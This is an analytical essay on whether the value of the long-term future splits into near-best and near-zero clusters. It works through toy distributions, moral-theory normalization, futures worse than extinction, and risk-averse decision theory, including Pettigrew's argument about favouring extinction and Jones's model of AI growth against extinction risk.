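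Moorhouse and MacAskill are more confident that value per unit of resources varies enormously, but they conclude instead that mostly-great futures are a narrow target that a surviving civilization would be unlikely to hit without aiming at it. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90%. They measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

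Part of their case is about scale. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the feasible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The rest of their case is that a single mistake could be ruinous. A small population of very happy people would achieve almost none of the possible value if total wellbeing is what matters, and on some rival views the same is true of a huge population of people with barely good lives. A society could deny rights to conscious digital beings, or give them votes and so hand control to the fastest-growing population. It could also fill space with blissful machines that lack friendship and understanding, which might be the best possible outcome or an almost total loss, depending on which theory of wellbeing is true.

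Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, the model's stand-in for the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48.

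This model has a narrow target but no upper cluster, because its density falls steadily from 0 to 1. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of 0.48. About 60% achieve between 1% and 50% of the best feasible value, and those futures supply around four fifths of the expected value. So even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the target is narrow, that doesn't imply that futures form two clusters. An upper cluster would require many civilizations to aim at the target and hit it. Their definition of a narrow target deliberately excludes this by assuming that nobody tries harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in Forethought's series, covers what happens when people do try.

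In his forum note *Value Is Binary*, Zach Stein-Perlman assigns substantial probability to futures at least 99% as good as the optimal one, substantial probability to futures worth between −1% and 1% of it, and little to anything else. He assumes that value is roughly proportional to resources, and he expects many civilizations to succeed. In the near-optimal futures, humanity builds superintelligent AI, reaches the limits of technology, works out what is good and then produces as much of it as possible. The note came up when Grilo (2022) asked readers of *How binary is longterm value?* what shape they thought the distribution had.

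He expects nearly all other futures to be worth very little because he thinks that producing one thing efficiently yields hardly any of another. If he is right, a civilization that used its resources to make as much as possible of something other than value would create only a negligible amount of value, as a side effect. It would be just as unlikely to create great disvalue by accident.

The argument is plausible for civilizations that single-mindedly maximize something unrelated to value. It is weaker for people who pursue their own happiness, because happiness is a good on most views. Stein-Perlman would presumably answer that these people would still achieve less than 1% of the optimum, but that answer assumes something close to extremity of the best. He also admits that he is partly relying on his difficulty imagining other kinds of future.

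In the discussion under Grilo's question, Charlie Guthmann objected to the upper bucket. He expects political struggles to continue after superintelligence, within societies and between stars, and he doubts that ethics has a correct solution. A civilization would also miss the 99% mark if it spent more than about a hundredth of its available time getting organized. Stein-Perlman replied that "optimal" should mean the future in which humanity acts as well as it can. He expects strong coordination and thinks events will move quickly by astronomical standards. The disagreement depends largely on whether a single decision-maker, or a group that agrees, will control nearly everything.

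The label "near-zero" can mislead. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future worth 1/100,000 of the best as barren or hollow. The present world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve no more than a tiny fraction of what is possible. It would be grouped with extinction only because the best future would be worth vastly more.

### Fifty orders of magnitude

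William Kiely, another participant in the discussion, argued that possible futures form two clusters because their values range so widely. He estimated that the largest economy that could originate from Earth in the next billion years would produce 10⁴² trillion dollars a year, about 10⁴⁰ times today's output. Today's economy supports about 10¹⁰ people, so he put the maximum at the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ happy lives per century. He conceded that the assumed link between output and value was highly dubious. His forecast put a lot of probability near this maximum, a lot at comparatively tiny values and much less in between. He thought it hard to make a plausible forecast over so many orders of magnitude that wasn't nearly binary.

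Grilo answered that a log-uniform distribution would suffice. It makes every factor of ten equally likely, so the future is as likely to be worth between 10 and 100 lives as between 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. If the distribution covers 50 orders of magnitude and is rescaled to run from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 1, the density at x is 1/(x × 50 ln 10), or about 1/(115x).

Only one of the 50 factors of ten lies between 0.1 and 1, so the future has a 2% chance of coming within a factor of ten of the maximum. The expected-value integral multiplies each value x by its density, which is proportional to 1/x, so intervals of equal width on the ordinary scale contribute equal amounts. The interval from 0.1 to 1 covers 90% of that scale and therefore supplies 90% of the expected value, which is about 0.0087.

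| Value as a share of the maximum | Probability | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | about 96% | about 1% |
| 1% to 99% | about 4% | about 98% |
| Above 99% | about 0.009% | about 1% |

This distribution has no upper cluster, because on an ordinary axis its density keeps falling all the way to the maximum. It looks a little like a two-peaked case because nearly all the probability is in a spike at zero, while nearly all the expected value comes from rare, enormously better futures. With Stein-Perlman's buckets, about 98% of the expected value comes from the middle range, which he thinks hardly ever occurs.

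The missing cluster near the best matters for decisions because the average future in the top factor of ten is worth only about 0.39. An action that raised all those futures to the maximum would add 0.02 × 0.61, or about 0.012, to the expected value, which is more than the current total of 0.0087. Someone maximizing the chance of reaching the top factor of ten would miss this gain, as with the uniform distribution earlier.

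A wide range also doesn't guarantee extremity of the best. If the efficiency of resource use is log-uniform over 50 orders of magnitude, the average of D* is about 1/136 of the average of D°, well above the 1/1000 that the condition requires. The range would have to cover roughly 240 orders of magnitude to meet it.

So besides a wide range, Kiely's argument needs a reason to think that a civilization that gets anywhere near the top will go nearly all the way. There may be such a reason for the amount of resources, since a civilization able to settle one distant galaxy could probably settle many. But being able to settle many galaxies doesn't mean it would use their resources well.

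### Dividing the resources

MacAskill and Assadi think resources may end up divided among groups with different values. Star systems may be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances, so the first division of space could last indefinitely. If only some groups produce valorium, the total depends on the share of resources they control, and could fall anywhere from about zero to the maximum. Individuals might also split their own resources between selfish projects and moral ones. Such divisions undermine clustering even if extremity of the best is true and most societies converge, as long as some never do. They may matter less if value has a low ceiling, because a modest share of the resources could then get near it, provided the other groups don't produce bads.

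The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* reaches a similar view from expectations about AI. Its author expects the future, like the present, to be a compromise among many stakeholders, because AI capabilities will arrive gradually and unevenly, humans will find it fairly easy to trade with AI systems, and humanity probably won't pursue the most ambitious moral goals. The essay doesn't argue for these expectations at length, so it is more useful as an example of how someone reaches a non-clustered forecast than as evidence for one.

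On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who appealed to agreement theorems also objected that dividing resources finely enough would restore the clusters. Suppose each group controls an equal share and independently has a 30% chance of using it perfectly, and otherwise produces nothing. With one group, the future is worth 1 with probability 30% and 0 with probability 70%. With two groups, it is worth 0.5 in 42% of cases, so intermediate outcomes become common. With 10,000 groups, the good and bad shares average out, and the total is almost always within 0.01 of 0.3. Including the chance of extinction before space settlement again produces two narrow clusters, one at 0 and one at 0.3.

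The objection is correct if the groups' values are independent, but the groups would more likely share a history, a legal framework or the same AI advisers. If the outcomes for every pair of groups have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total stays at or above about 0.2 however many groups there are. The total would also stay spread out if a few groups had very large shares.

Even if the groups were fully independent, the upper cluster could move. If better moral education raised each group's chance from 30% to 31%, the total would rise from 0.30 to 0.31, which is more than twice the standard deviation within the cluster. Dichotomy rules out such a shift. With an 80% chance of survival, the change would be worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by about 2.7 percentage points. The commenter thought an average over so many groups would be hard to influence. That may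 be right, but then the reason to favour reducing extinction risk would be this difficulty rather than clustering.

### Averaging over several distributions

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that uncertainty about the distribution puts more probability in the middle, as averaging the beta distributions did earlier. But those distributions shared a scale from 0 to 1, and different moral theories need not share a scale.

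Suppose a person gives half her credence to a theory on which the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or M, and half to a theory on which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If M is 1, her combined distribution has 40% of its probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If M is 1,000, every outcome on the second theory is in the bottom thousandth of the scale. Her combined distribution then has 75% of its probability at or near zero and 25% at 1,000, so it has two peaks even though she is only half convinced of the theory that produces them.

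Neither theory determines M. A moral theory that ranks gambles fixes the ratios between differences in value but leaves the unit open, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Philosophers have proposed several ways to put different theories on a common scale, but they disagree about which is right and whether the comparison even makes sense. MacAskill and Assadi test five of these methods. The table shows how supposing that value has a low ceiling, or that extremity of the best is true, affects the best outcomes.

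| Normalization | What every theory must agree on | Best outcomes if value has a low ceiling | Best outcomes if extremity of the best is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes | equal | equal |
| Best-zero | the gap between the best outcome and zero | equal | equal |
| Worst-zero | the gap between the worst outcome and zero | worse | depends on the worst outcomes |
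| Variance | the variance of value over outcomes | worse | better |
| Standard value | the gap between two ordinary outcomes, such as the actual world and one with an extra stubbed toe | worse | better |

The entries marked "worse" assume that the worst outcomes are worse than the best are good. The "equal" entry under Range holds when value is measured upwards from the worst outcome. If value is measured from zero instead, the best outcomes would be worth less under a theory with a low ceiling on good and far greater scope for bad. No method makes the best outcomes better under a low ceiling, so someone who believes value is bounded cannot use any of these methods to stop averaging from removing the clusters.

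A believer in convergence might argue that the stakes are higher if surviving societies converge, because convergence suggests that there are moral facts to discover, and little would be at stake without them. MacAskill and Assadi reply that moral facts don't imply convergence, because people could ignore them or shield themselves from them. The commenter on the forum added that many philosophers who deny independent moral facts still hold that people ought to help the poor whatever their own attitudes, and see no reason to think the stakes are lower.

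That leaves extremity of the best, which does raise the stakes under Variance and Standard value. MacAskill and Assadi object that these methods lead to fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate every decision. Suppose a person thinks the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as typical uses, but gives 10% credence to its being 1,000 times as good, 1% to 100,000 times and 0.1% to ten billion times. These last three views contribute 100, 1,000 and ten million to the expected value, so the least likely view outweighs the rest. Adding ever more extreme views makes the expected value grow without limit unless credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, and MacAskill and Assadi think it would be irrational to be so confident against the extreme views. Physical limits don't stop this growth, because they restrict what anyone can build with a joule of energy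 but not how much better one result can be than another under a moral theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object to Range, Best-zero and Worst-zero. In the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. For choices of a known size, this discovery would have cut the weight these methods give to theories without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that absurd and find Variance more plausible. MacAskill is an author of both works, which together raise a serious objection to every method in the table.

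The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which very probably leads to a common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If they treat the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future as the same on every theory, the cautious option wins by a wide margin, and with Variance it wins narrowly. If they instead compare theories in pairs, looking for cases in which the same amount seems to be at stake on both, the ambitious option wins easily.

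Averaging can therefore fill the middle of the distribution or leave it almost empty, and there is no agreed way to tell which it will do. The division of resources is stronger evidence against Dichotomy, because it can produce middling futures within a single moral theory.

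## What changes if the worst outcomes are worse than nothing, or if the decision-maker dislikes risk?

So far, the lower cluster has been at zero, which is the value of extinction if a future with nobody in it is worth nothing. But a future in which civilization survives could be worse than extinction if it contained more suffering than happiness. If such futures are possible, even a risk-neutral decision-maker can't assume that survival is better than extinction. A risk-averse decision-maker gives extra weight to the worst outcome, so it matters a great deal to her whether that outcome is extinction or a long and miserable future.

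### Three clusters instead of two

Let a good future be worth +G, extinction 0 and a bad future −B. If civilization survives, the future is bad with probability q and good otherwise. The expected value of survival is (1 − q)G − qB, which is positive only if q is below G/(G + B).

| How bad a bad future is | Survival has positive expected value if q is below |
|---|---|
| As bad as a good future is good | 50% |
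| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 10²² times as bad | about 1 in 10²² |

If some surviving futures are worth almost nothing, the test is whether the probability of a good future times G exceeds the probability of a bad one times B.

Maximizing the chance of a good outcome maximizes expected value when there are only two possible values, even if one is negative. The rule fails here because there is a third. With a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0, a 79% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of a bad future, worth −100, the expected value is 0.79 − 1 = −0.21. An action that eliminates extinction but leaves the ratio of good to bad futures unchanged raises the chance of a good future to 98.75% and the chance of a bad one to 1.25%, so expected value falls to about −0.26. An action that instead turns half of the bad futures into extinctions leaves the chance of a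 good future at 79% but raises expected value to 0.29.

A follower of Maxipok would choose the first action, because a permanently miserable civilization and an extinct one both count as existential catastrophes. In the earlier formula for an action's value, the difference between the two outcomes appears only in the extra term for making catastrophes less bad, and here that term outweighs the rest of the formula.

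### A ceiling on good but no floor under bad

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that this problem is especially serious for anyone who thinks value has a low ceiling. They imagine a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which the solar system's resources sustain a huge number of beings through very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or create a powerful technology. With probability p, the technology painlessly ends civilization before the suffering begins. Otherwise, it makes the infernotopia ten times as large.

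If ten times as many tormented beings are ten times as bad, the technology is the better gamble when p, the chance of the painless end, is above 0.9. (The essay gives p below 0.1, apparently a slip, since it is the chance of the larger infernotopia that must be below 0.1.) MacAskill and Assadi find it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to the number of tormented beings. They think a large enough expansion would make any infernotopia twice as bad, so there is no limit to how bad one could be.

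If a common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, the best possible future is only a little better than one such utopia, while a future that devoted all of the roughly 10²² accessible star systems to suffering would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best future is above it (last row of the table). Anyone who gives that future a probability above one in 10²² has to conclude that survival has negative expected value, and promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do.

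MacAskill and Assadi don't recommend this. They raise it to show that Maxipok can't be defended by assuming a low ceiling. They add that it wouldn't produce two clusters either, since bad futures could fall anywhere between zero and the worst possible. If resources were divided among several groups and some produced bads, the total value would probably be negative.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on a probability of one in 10²². A ceiling prevents fanaticism about enormous goods, but without a matching floor, tiny chances of enormous bads dominate every decision. So anyone who adopted a ceiling for this reason has the same reason to want a floor, and must then accept that some infernotopias are hardly worse than others a tenth of their size. That is a drawback, though perhaps a smaller one than favouring extinction because of a one-in-10²² chance.

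A commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's forum post doubted that the far future could contain vast numbers of bad lives. The commenter argued that if a life is bad when the person living it would rather die, and future people are able to end their lives, few bad lives would continue, except where someone deliberately creates suffering to threaten altruists. This argument is reasonable for free adults, but it doesn't cover farmed animals, prisoners under close guard or digital minds whose owners decide when they run. It also couldn't lower the probability of an enormous infernotopia to anywhere near one in 10²², because no argument about human motives justifies that much confidence.

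### If nobody can tell whether the future is good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a milder conclusion by arguing from our ignorance of the far future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts declined towards chance about five years out, whereas estimates of the value of humanity's survival assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. The preprint argues that if we are completely ignorant about conditions so far ahead, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely, and our distribution over value should be symmetric around zero. The expected value of the long-term future then falls from the equivalent of 10²⁸ or more lives to zero.

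Preventing extinction would still save the people who would have died in it. Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 10¹⁴ good lives are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is equivalent to saving a million lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same cut is equivalent to saving about 80.

This result requires exact symmetry, and a tiny departure from it makes the expected value enormous again. If the future is worth plus or minus 10²⁸ and the chance that it is good is 50.01%, the expected value is 2 × 10²⁴. At 49.99% it is −2 × 10²⁴. Past forecasting failures show that nobody should be confident whether the probability is above or below 50%, but not that it is exactly 50%. People who want to make their descendants happy surely outnumber those who want to make them miserable, which is some reason to lean towards the positive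 side. The preprint also considers a weaker form of ignorance that allows for such evidence, and in that case the answer depends partly on how many people the future will contain.

### How much of the expected suffering lies in the worst futures?

Even if survival is good in expectation, someone who wants to reduce suffering has to decide whether to concentrate on the worst scenarios. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann approaches this choice by asking how expected suffering is distributed, and specifically what fraction of it falls in the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of futures. If the fraction is large, it makes sense to study particular terrible scenarios and how to prevent them. Otherwise it is better to look for measures that help across many futures.

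Baumann suggests several tests for whether the worst outcomes dominate, but admits that the thresholds are arbitrary. The worst outcomes might count as dominant, for example, if the worst 1% account for more than half of expected suffering, if the worst 5% account for more than 80%, or if the Gini coefficient is at least 0.75. This coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, would be 0 here if every future contained the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if nearly all of it occurred in a few futures. The essay gives formulas for the Gini coefficients of some common distributions, and the shares below follow from the same distributions.

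| Distribution of suffering | Gini | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.50 | 6% | 20% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% | 76% |

A log-normal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. Baumann thinks this is a plausible model of future suffering, with factors such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value. If σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 2, the worst outcomes dominate by the Gini test but not by the other two tests. The Pareto distribution has nearly the same Gini coefficient but puts almost twice as much of the suffering in the worst 1%. The choice of test therefore matters about as much as the choice of distribution. The shares in the worst 1% and 5% seem more useful than the Gini coefficient because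 they correspond to sets of futures that someone could try to prevent.

Deaths in wars appear to follow a Pareto distribution, in which the largest events account for much of the total. Even so, Baumann recommends devoting a significant part of effort, but not all of it, to the worst cases of future suffering, as police forces do with the worst crimes. He also points out that the worst scenarios may be the hardest to prevent, in which case effort should go elsewhere even if they contain most of the suffering.

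The three-cluster picture is more extreme. If bad futures have a total probability of 1% and the others contain hardly any suffering, the bad futures account for almost all of the expected suffering.

### When there is no expected value

Heavy tails can leave expected value undefined, as well as concentrate it in rare outcomes. The standard illustration is the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, on toss n, and the prize is 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. Multiplying each prize by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. In that order, the sum approaches about 0.69. If we instead add one gain and then two losses each time, the sum approaches about 0.35, and we can reach any total by choosing the order. The game has no expected value because no order is the right one.

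Hayden Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our real prospects resemble this game. He considers the period beyond what our evidence covers and imagines civilization spreading into clusters so far apart that no disaster in one can reach the others. Each cluster may die off or, with at least equal probability, found a new one. Value is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan, and the average year may be good or bad.

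In the borderline case, where founding and dying are equally likely, the chance that the total exceeds N falls in proportion to 1/√N. A civilization a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely, so each hundredfold step contributes about ten times as much to the average as the one before. The good side of the distribution adds up to plus infinity and the bad side to minus infinity, so the overall average is undefined. This is true even if good futures are much more likely than bad ones, because both sides are still infinite.

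Giving the model a low probability doesn't help, because any mixture that includes it with a probability above zero also lacks an expected value. Someone who compares options only by expected value, and adds up the value of lives wherever and whenever they occur, could then never call one option better than another. She couldn't say that saving a child's life improves the world, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

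Two bounded clusters avoid the problem. If every future is worth between −B and G, the expected value must also lie between −B and G, whatever the probabilities. This holds for any distribution on a bounded scale, with or without two peaks, but it requires certainty about the bounds. MacAskill and Assadi note that current physics seems to allow only finitely many arrangements of matter in the accessible universe, which would provide those bounds. Wilkinson would reply that we don't know this, and that even a small chance of being wrong brings the heavy tails back. If only the good outcomes are bounded and the bad ones have a heavy tail, the expected value is minus infinity rather than undefined.

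One way to avoid this problem is to give up risk neutrality. Wilkinson shows that every one of these options has a finite expected utility if the utility function flattens quickly enough for both very large gains and very large losses. He thinks this is unnecessary, because he argues that a stronger extension of expected value theory can handle such prospects without giving up risk neutrality, although several existing extensions can't. Flattening the function for losses is also an odd form of caution, because it makes a chooser willing to gamble when all the outcomes are bad.

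### Disliking risk when extinction is the worst outcome

The usual way to represent dislike of risk is a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as value increases. Suppose utility is the square root of value on the scale from 0 to 1. A coin toss between futures worth 0 and 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A guaranteed future worth 0.5 has the same expected value but a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the decision-maker prefers it. A guaranteed future worth only 0.25 has the same utility as the coin toss, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

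The three beta distributions compared earlier, which all have a mean of 0.5, no longer tie. To someone with this utility function, the two-peaked one is as good as a guaranteed 0.31, the uniform one as good as 0.44 and the one with a single central peak as good as 0.49.

Concavity makes no difference if the only possible values are 0 and 1, but it matters when an option offers a value in between. In the world-government case, square-root utility raises the break-even loss from 1% to about 2%, because √0.98 is about 0.99. A modest dislike of risk makes Maxipok slightly easier to accept, but the 5% loss in MacAskill and Assadi's example still exceeds the break-even point.

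In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when to continue with AI and when to stop. AI might speed up economic growth, but a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with human values might kill everyone. Markus' Academy (2023), a lecture series where Jones presented the work, describes two models in which a social planner chooses whether to use AI. The first model uses logarithmic utility.

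In a simple version of that model with round numbers, using AI raises living standards by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The planner can stop using AI at any time and cares about the living standard reached by then, if humanity survives. Extinction has a utility of 0 and today's living standard has a utility of 6, in units where a 1% rise in today's consumption adds 0.01. With logarithmic utility, a living standard c times today's has a utility of 6 + ln c.

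Each year of growth then adds about 0.1 to utility, and each year of risk reduces expected utility by 1% of what people already have. At the start that loss is 0.06, so the planner goes ahead. The loss rises to 0.1, equal to the gain from growth, when utility reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich, but there was a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.

The curvature parameter γ describes how fast the utility of extra consumption falls as consumption, c, rises. One more unit of consumption adds utility proportional to 1/c^γ, and utility is logarithmic when γ is 1.

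| γ | Utility | Years of AI use | Final living standard | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

The drop between the first two rows is steep because utility has no upper limit when γ is 1 but can never exceed 7 when γ is 2. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise utility only from its present 6 to 7, so the planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most one in seven to get it. When γ is 3, the limit is one in thirteen. The annual risk matters as much as the curvature. If it were 2% rather than 1%, the first year would subtract 0.12 from expected utility and add only 0.1, so even the planner with logarithmic utility would never begin.

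A risk-neutral utilitarian would arrive at the same table if she believed that utility measured wellbeing and that a tenfold rise in income made people only somewhat happier, so the curvature here need not come from disliking risk. The table covers only gains in consumption. If AI instead doubled the length of everyone's life without changing its quality, lifetime utility would double, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 50% whatever the value of γ.

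Tom Houlden (2024) summarized the paper for non-economists in a forum post and extended it to decisions about pausing AI. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind his table of optimal pauses had mistakenly found local rather than global optima. In the corrected results, a pause is optimal in some cases where it was not in the original.

### Weighting outcomes by their rank

Concave utility represents caution as a belief that each additional unit of value matters less. The philosopher Lara Buchak objects that a person can care equally about every unit and still want to avoid a bad result. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains her theory with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. One nature reserve guarantees her 49 new species. Another offers 100 if the migration hasn't started and none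 if it has, and she thinks each equally likely. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the second reserve, because its expected number of new species is 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for that choice by adding a risk function R. It turns probabilities into weights, rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1, and reflects the person's attitude to risk. For an option with three outcomes, of utility u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and probability p₁, p₂ and p₃, it can be written as

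REU = u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

The sum starts with the value of the worst outcome, because the chooser is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If R curves upwards, as x² does, improvements get less weight than their probabilities and the chooser is risk-averse. With R(x) = x^1.5, the second reserve is worth R(0.5) × 100, or about 35 species, so Sheila would prefer a guarantee of anything above that.

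*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* attributes to Buchak the claim that moral decisions require strong risk avoidance by default, especially when they mainly affect future people. When extinction is the worst outcome, this favours preventing it. According to Pettigrew, Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that we must spend a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on the health of people alive today. She also argued that we must spend it on their health rather than on improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future.

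### When misery is the worst outcome

Pettigrew reaches the opposite conclusion about extinction by adding a future that is worse than extinction. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy life and compares two imaginary charities with doing nothing. The Happy Future Fund tries to bring about a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. He assumes that the Happy Future Fund also makes a long miserable future slightly more likely, because it may make the future long without making it happy. In the table, ε is one in ten billion.

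| Future | Value | Present probability | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3ε | −2ε |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | nearly 99.9% | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +ε | −2ε |

The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value. It adds 3ε to the probability of the best outcome and ε to the probability of the worst, for a net gain of about two billion happy life years. But Pettigrew finds that under the risk function R(x) = xⁿ with n above 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks last and the Quiet End Foundation ranks first.

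The ranking reverses because the best future is so improbable. The function x^1.5 is almost flat near zero, so a small increase in a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of about 0.0015, while an equal increase in the chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1.5. The Happy Future Fund's three-to-one advantage is far too small to offset that difference. On these figures, the ranking reverses at a much lower level of risk aversion than Pettigrew requires, including at n = 1.1, where Sheila would accept about 47 species for certain in place of her coin toss for 100.

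His revised paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), uses different figures. The probability of extinction is 1 in 100, that of the long happy future (p) is 1 in 100,000, and that of the long miserable one (s) is 1 in 10 million. Each charity changes the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities grow or shrink in proportion. With the risk function xⁿ, the Quiet End Foundation does better roughly when pⁿ is less than s. The threshold for n is slightly above 1.4.

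If futures clustered near the best, p would be far larger. If the long happy future had a 50% chance and the long miserable one as much as 1%, n would have to be about 6.7 before the conclusion followed. Sheila would then accept one species for certain over a coin toss for 100, which hardly seems like reasonable caution. So Pettigrew's argument is powerful only against people who think a superb future is unlikely. Many longtermists do think so, including anyone who agrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill that the target is narrow.

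### Whose caution should count?

Pettigrew's argument so far applies only to people who are themselves risk-averse. He extends it with the case of eight roped climbers whose leader must decide for the group whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm people, the preferences of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people today are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a bold philanthropist might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

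This step seems weaker. The climbers exist whatever the leader decides, but most of the people in Pettigrew's futures exist only if humanity survives. It is hard to see how hastening extinction would respect the attitudes of people who would then never live. Future people might also become less risk-averse as the scarcity that may have shaped human caution disappears. Pettigrew answers that people in the happy future suffer no harm, and that those in the miserable one have the stronger claim to have their caution respected.

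Another objection is to his measure of value. If art, science and knowledge are good in themselves, they add to the value of the long happy future, and nothing comparable makes the long miserable future worse. Pettigrew grants that enough of this extra value could reverse the result. But in his first set of figures, with n at 1.5, the long happy future would have to be hundreds of times better than pleasure alone makes it for the Happy Future Fund to beat doing nothing.

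Critics object that Buchak's theory can lead to choices that are worse however things turn out. Sheila might face a second trip on which the risky reserve has 100 new species only if the migration *has* started. If she takes the safe option both times, she sees 98 species, whereas taking the risky option both times guarantees 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knew about both trips in advance, she would plan for them together and choose the risky pair. That is a fair answer for birdwatching, but it gives a cautious philanthropist little help, because there is no second future to offset a bad outcome in the first.

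In the revised paper, Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude, though he expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's measure of value or consequentialist ethics. But his two charities leave out the option of working directly to make a long miserable future less likely, for instance by opposing the kind of permanent oligarchy that he imagines enslaving most of humanity. With his first set of figures, moving 2ε of probability from the miserable future to extinction, without changing the probability of the happy one, would beat the Quiet End Foundation at every level of risk aversion. Moving it to the mediocre future would be better still. Risk aversion leads to a preference for extinction only if no real project could do this as cheaply, which is an empirical question.

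## What follows from not knowing whether the risk is very low or very high?

In the examples so far, the decision-maker knew how likely each outcome was. Often, though, she can't tell whether a risk is very low or very high. For a single bet, only her average probability matters, as it did for the forecaster who thought the risk was either 2% or 60%.

The average probability of winning is enough to calculate a bet's expected payoff because the expected payoff is a linear function of that probability. Many other quantities that matter to a decision-maker, such as the chance of surviving the same danger fifty times, are nonlinear functions of the probability involved, and using the average for those can be badly misleading.

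### Facing the same danger every year

Suppose the annual risk of extinction is either 0.1% or 10%, with equal probability, and stays the same from year to year. At 0.1%, civilization has a 95% chance of lasting 50 years. At 10%, the chance is about 0.5%. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 48%. The average annual risk is 5.05%, but a civilization that faced that risk every year would have only a 7.5% chance of lasting 50 years.

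The two calculations give the same result for the first year but diverge afterwards. Survival is more likely in the low-risk world, so each year of survival is evidence that we are in that world.

| Years survived | Probability of the low-risk world | Risk in the next year | Chance of getting this far | Same chance at a constant 5.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.7% | 67% | 60% |
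| 20 | 89% | 1.2% | 55% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.15% | 48% | 7.5% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.10% | 45% | 0.6% |

The 48% is an average of two survival chances, so it is correct even if nobody learns more about the risk. This kind of uncertainty never makes long-run survival less likely than it would be at the average rate. Over two years, it raises the chance of survival by exactly the variance of the rate. The gap grows over more years, then shrinks as both chances become small.

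In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) uses the same mathematics to derive the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. He shows that it arises even when the hazard rate (the risk of ending in the next moment) is constant or rising, so long as there is a probability distribution over how large the rate is. People often think the effect requires a hazard rate that falls over time.

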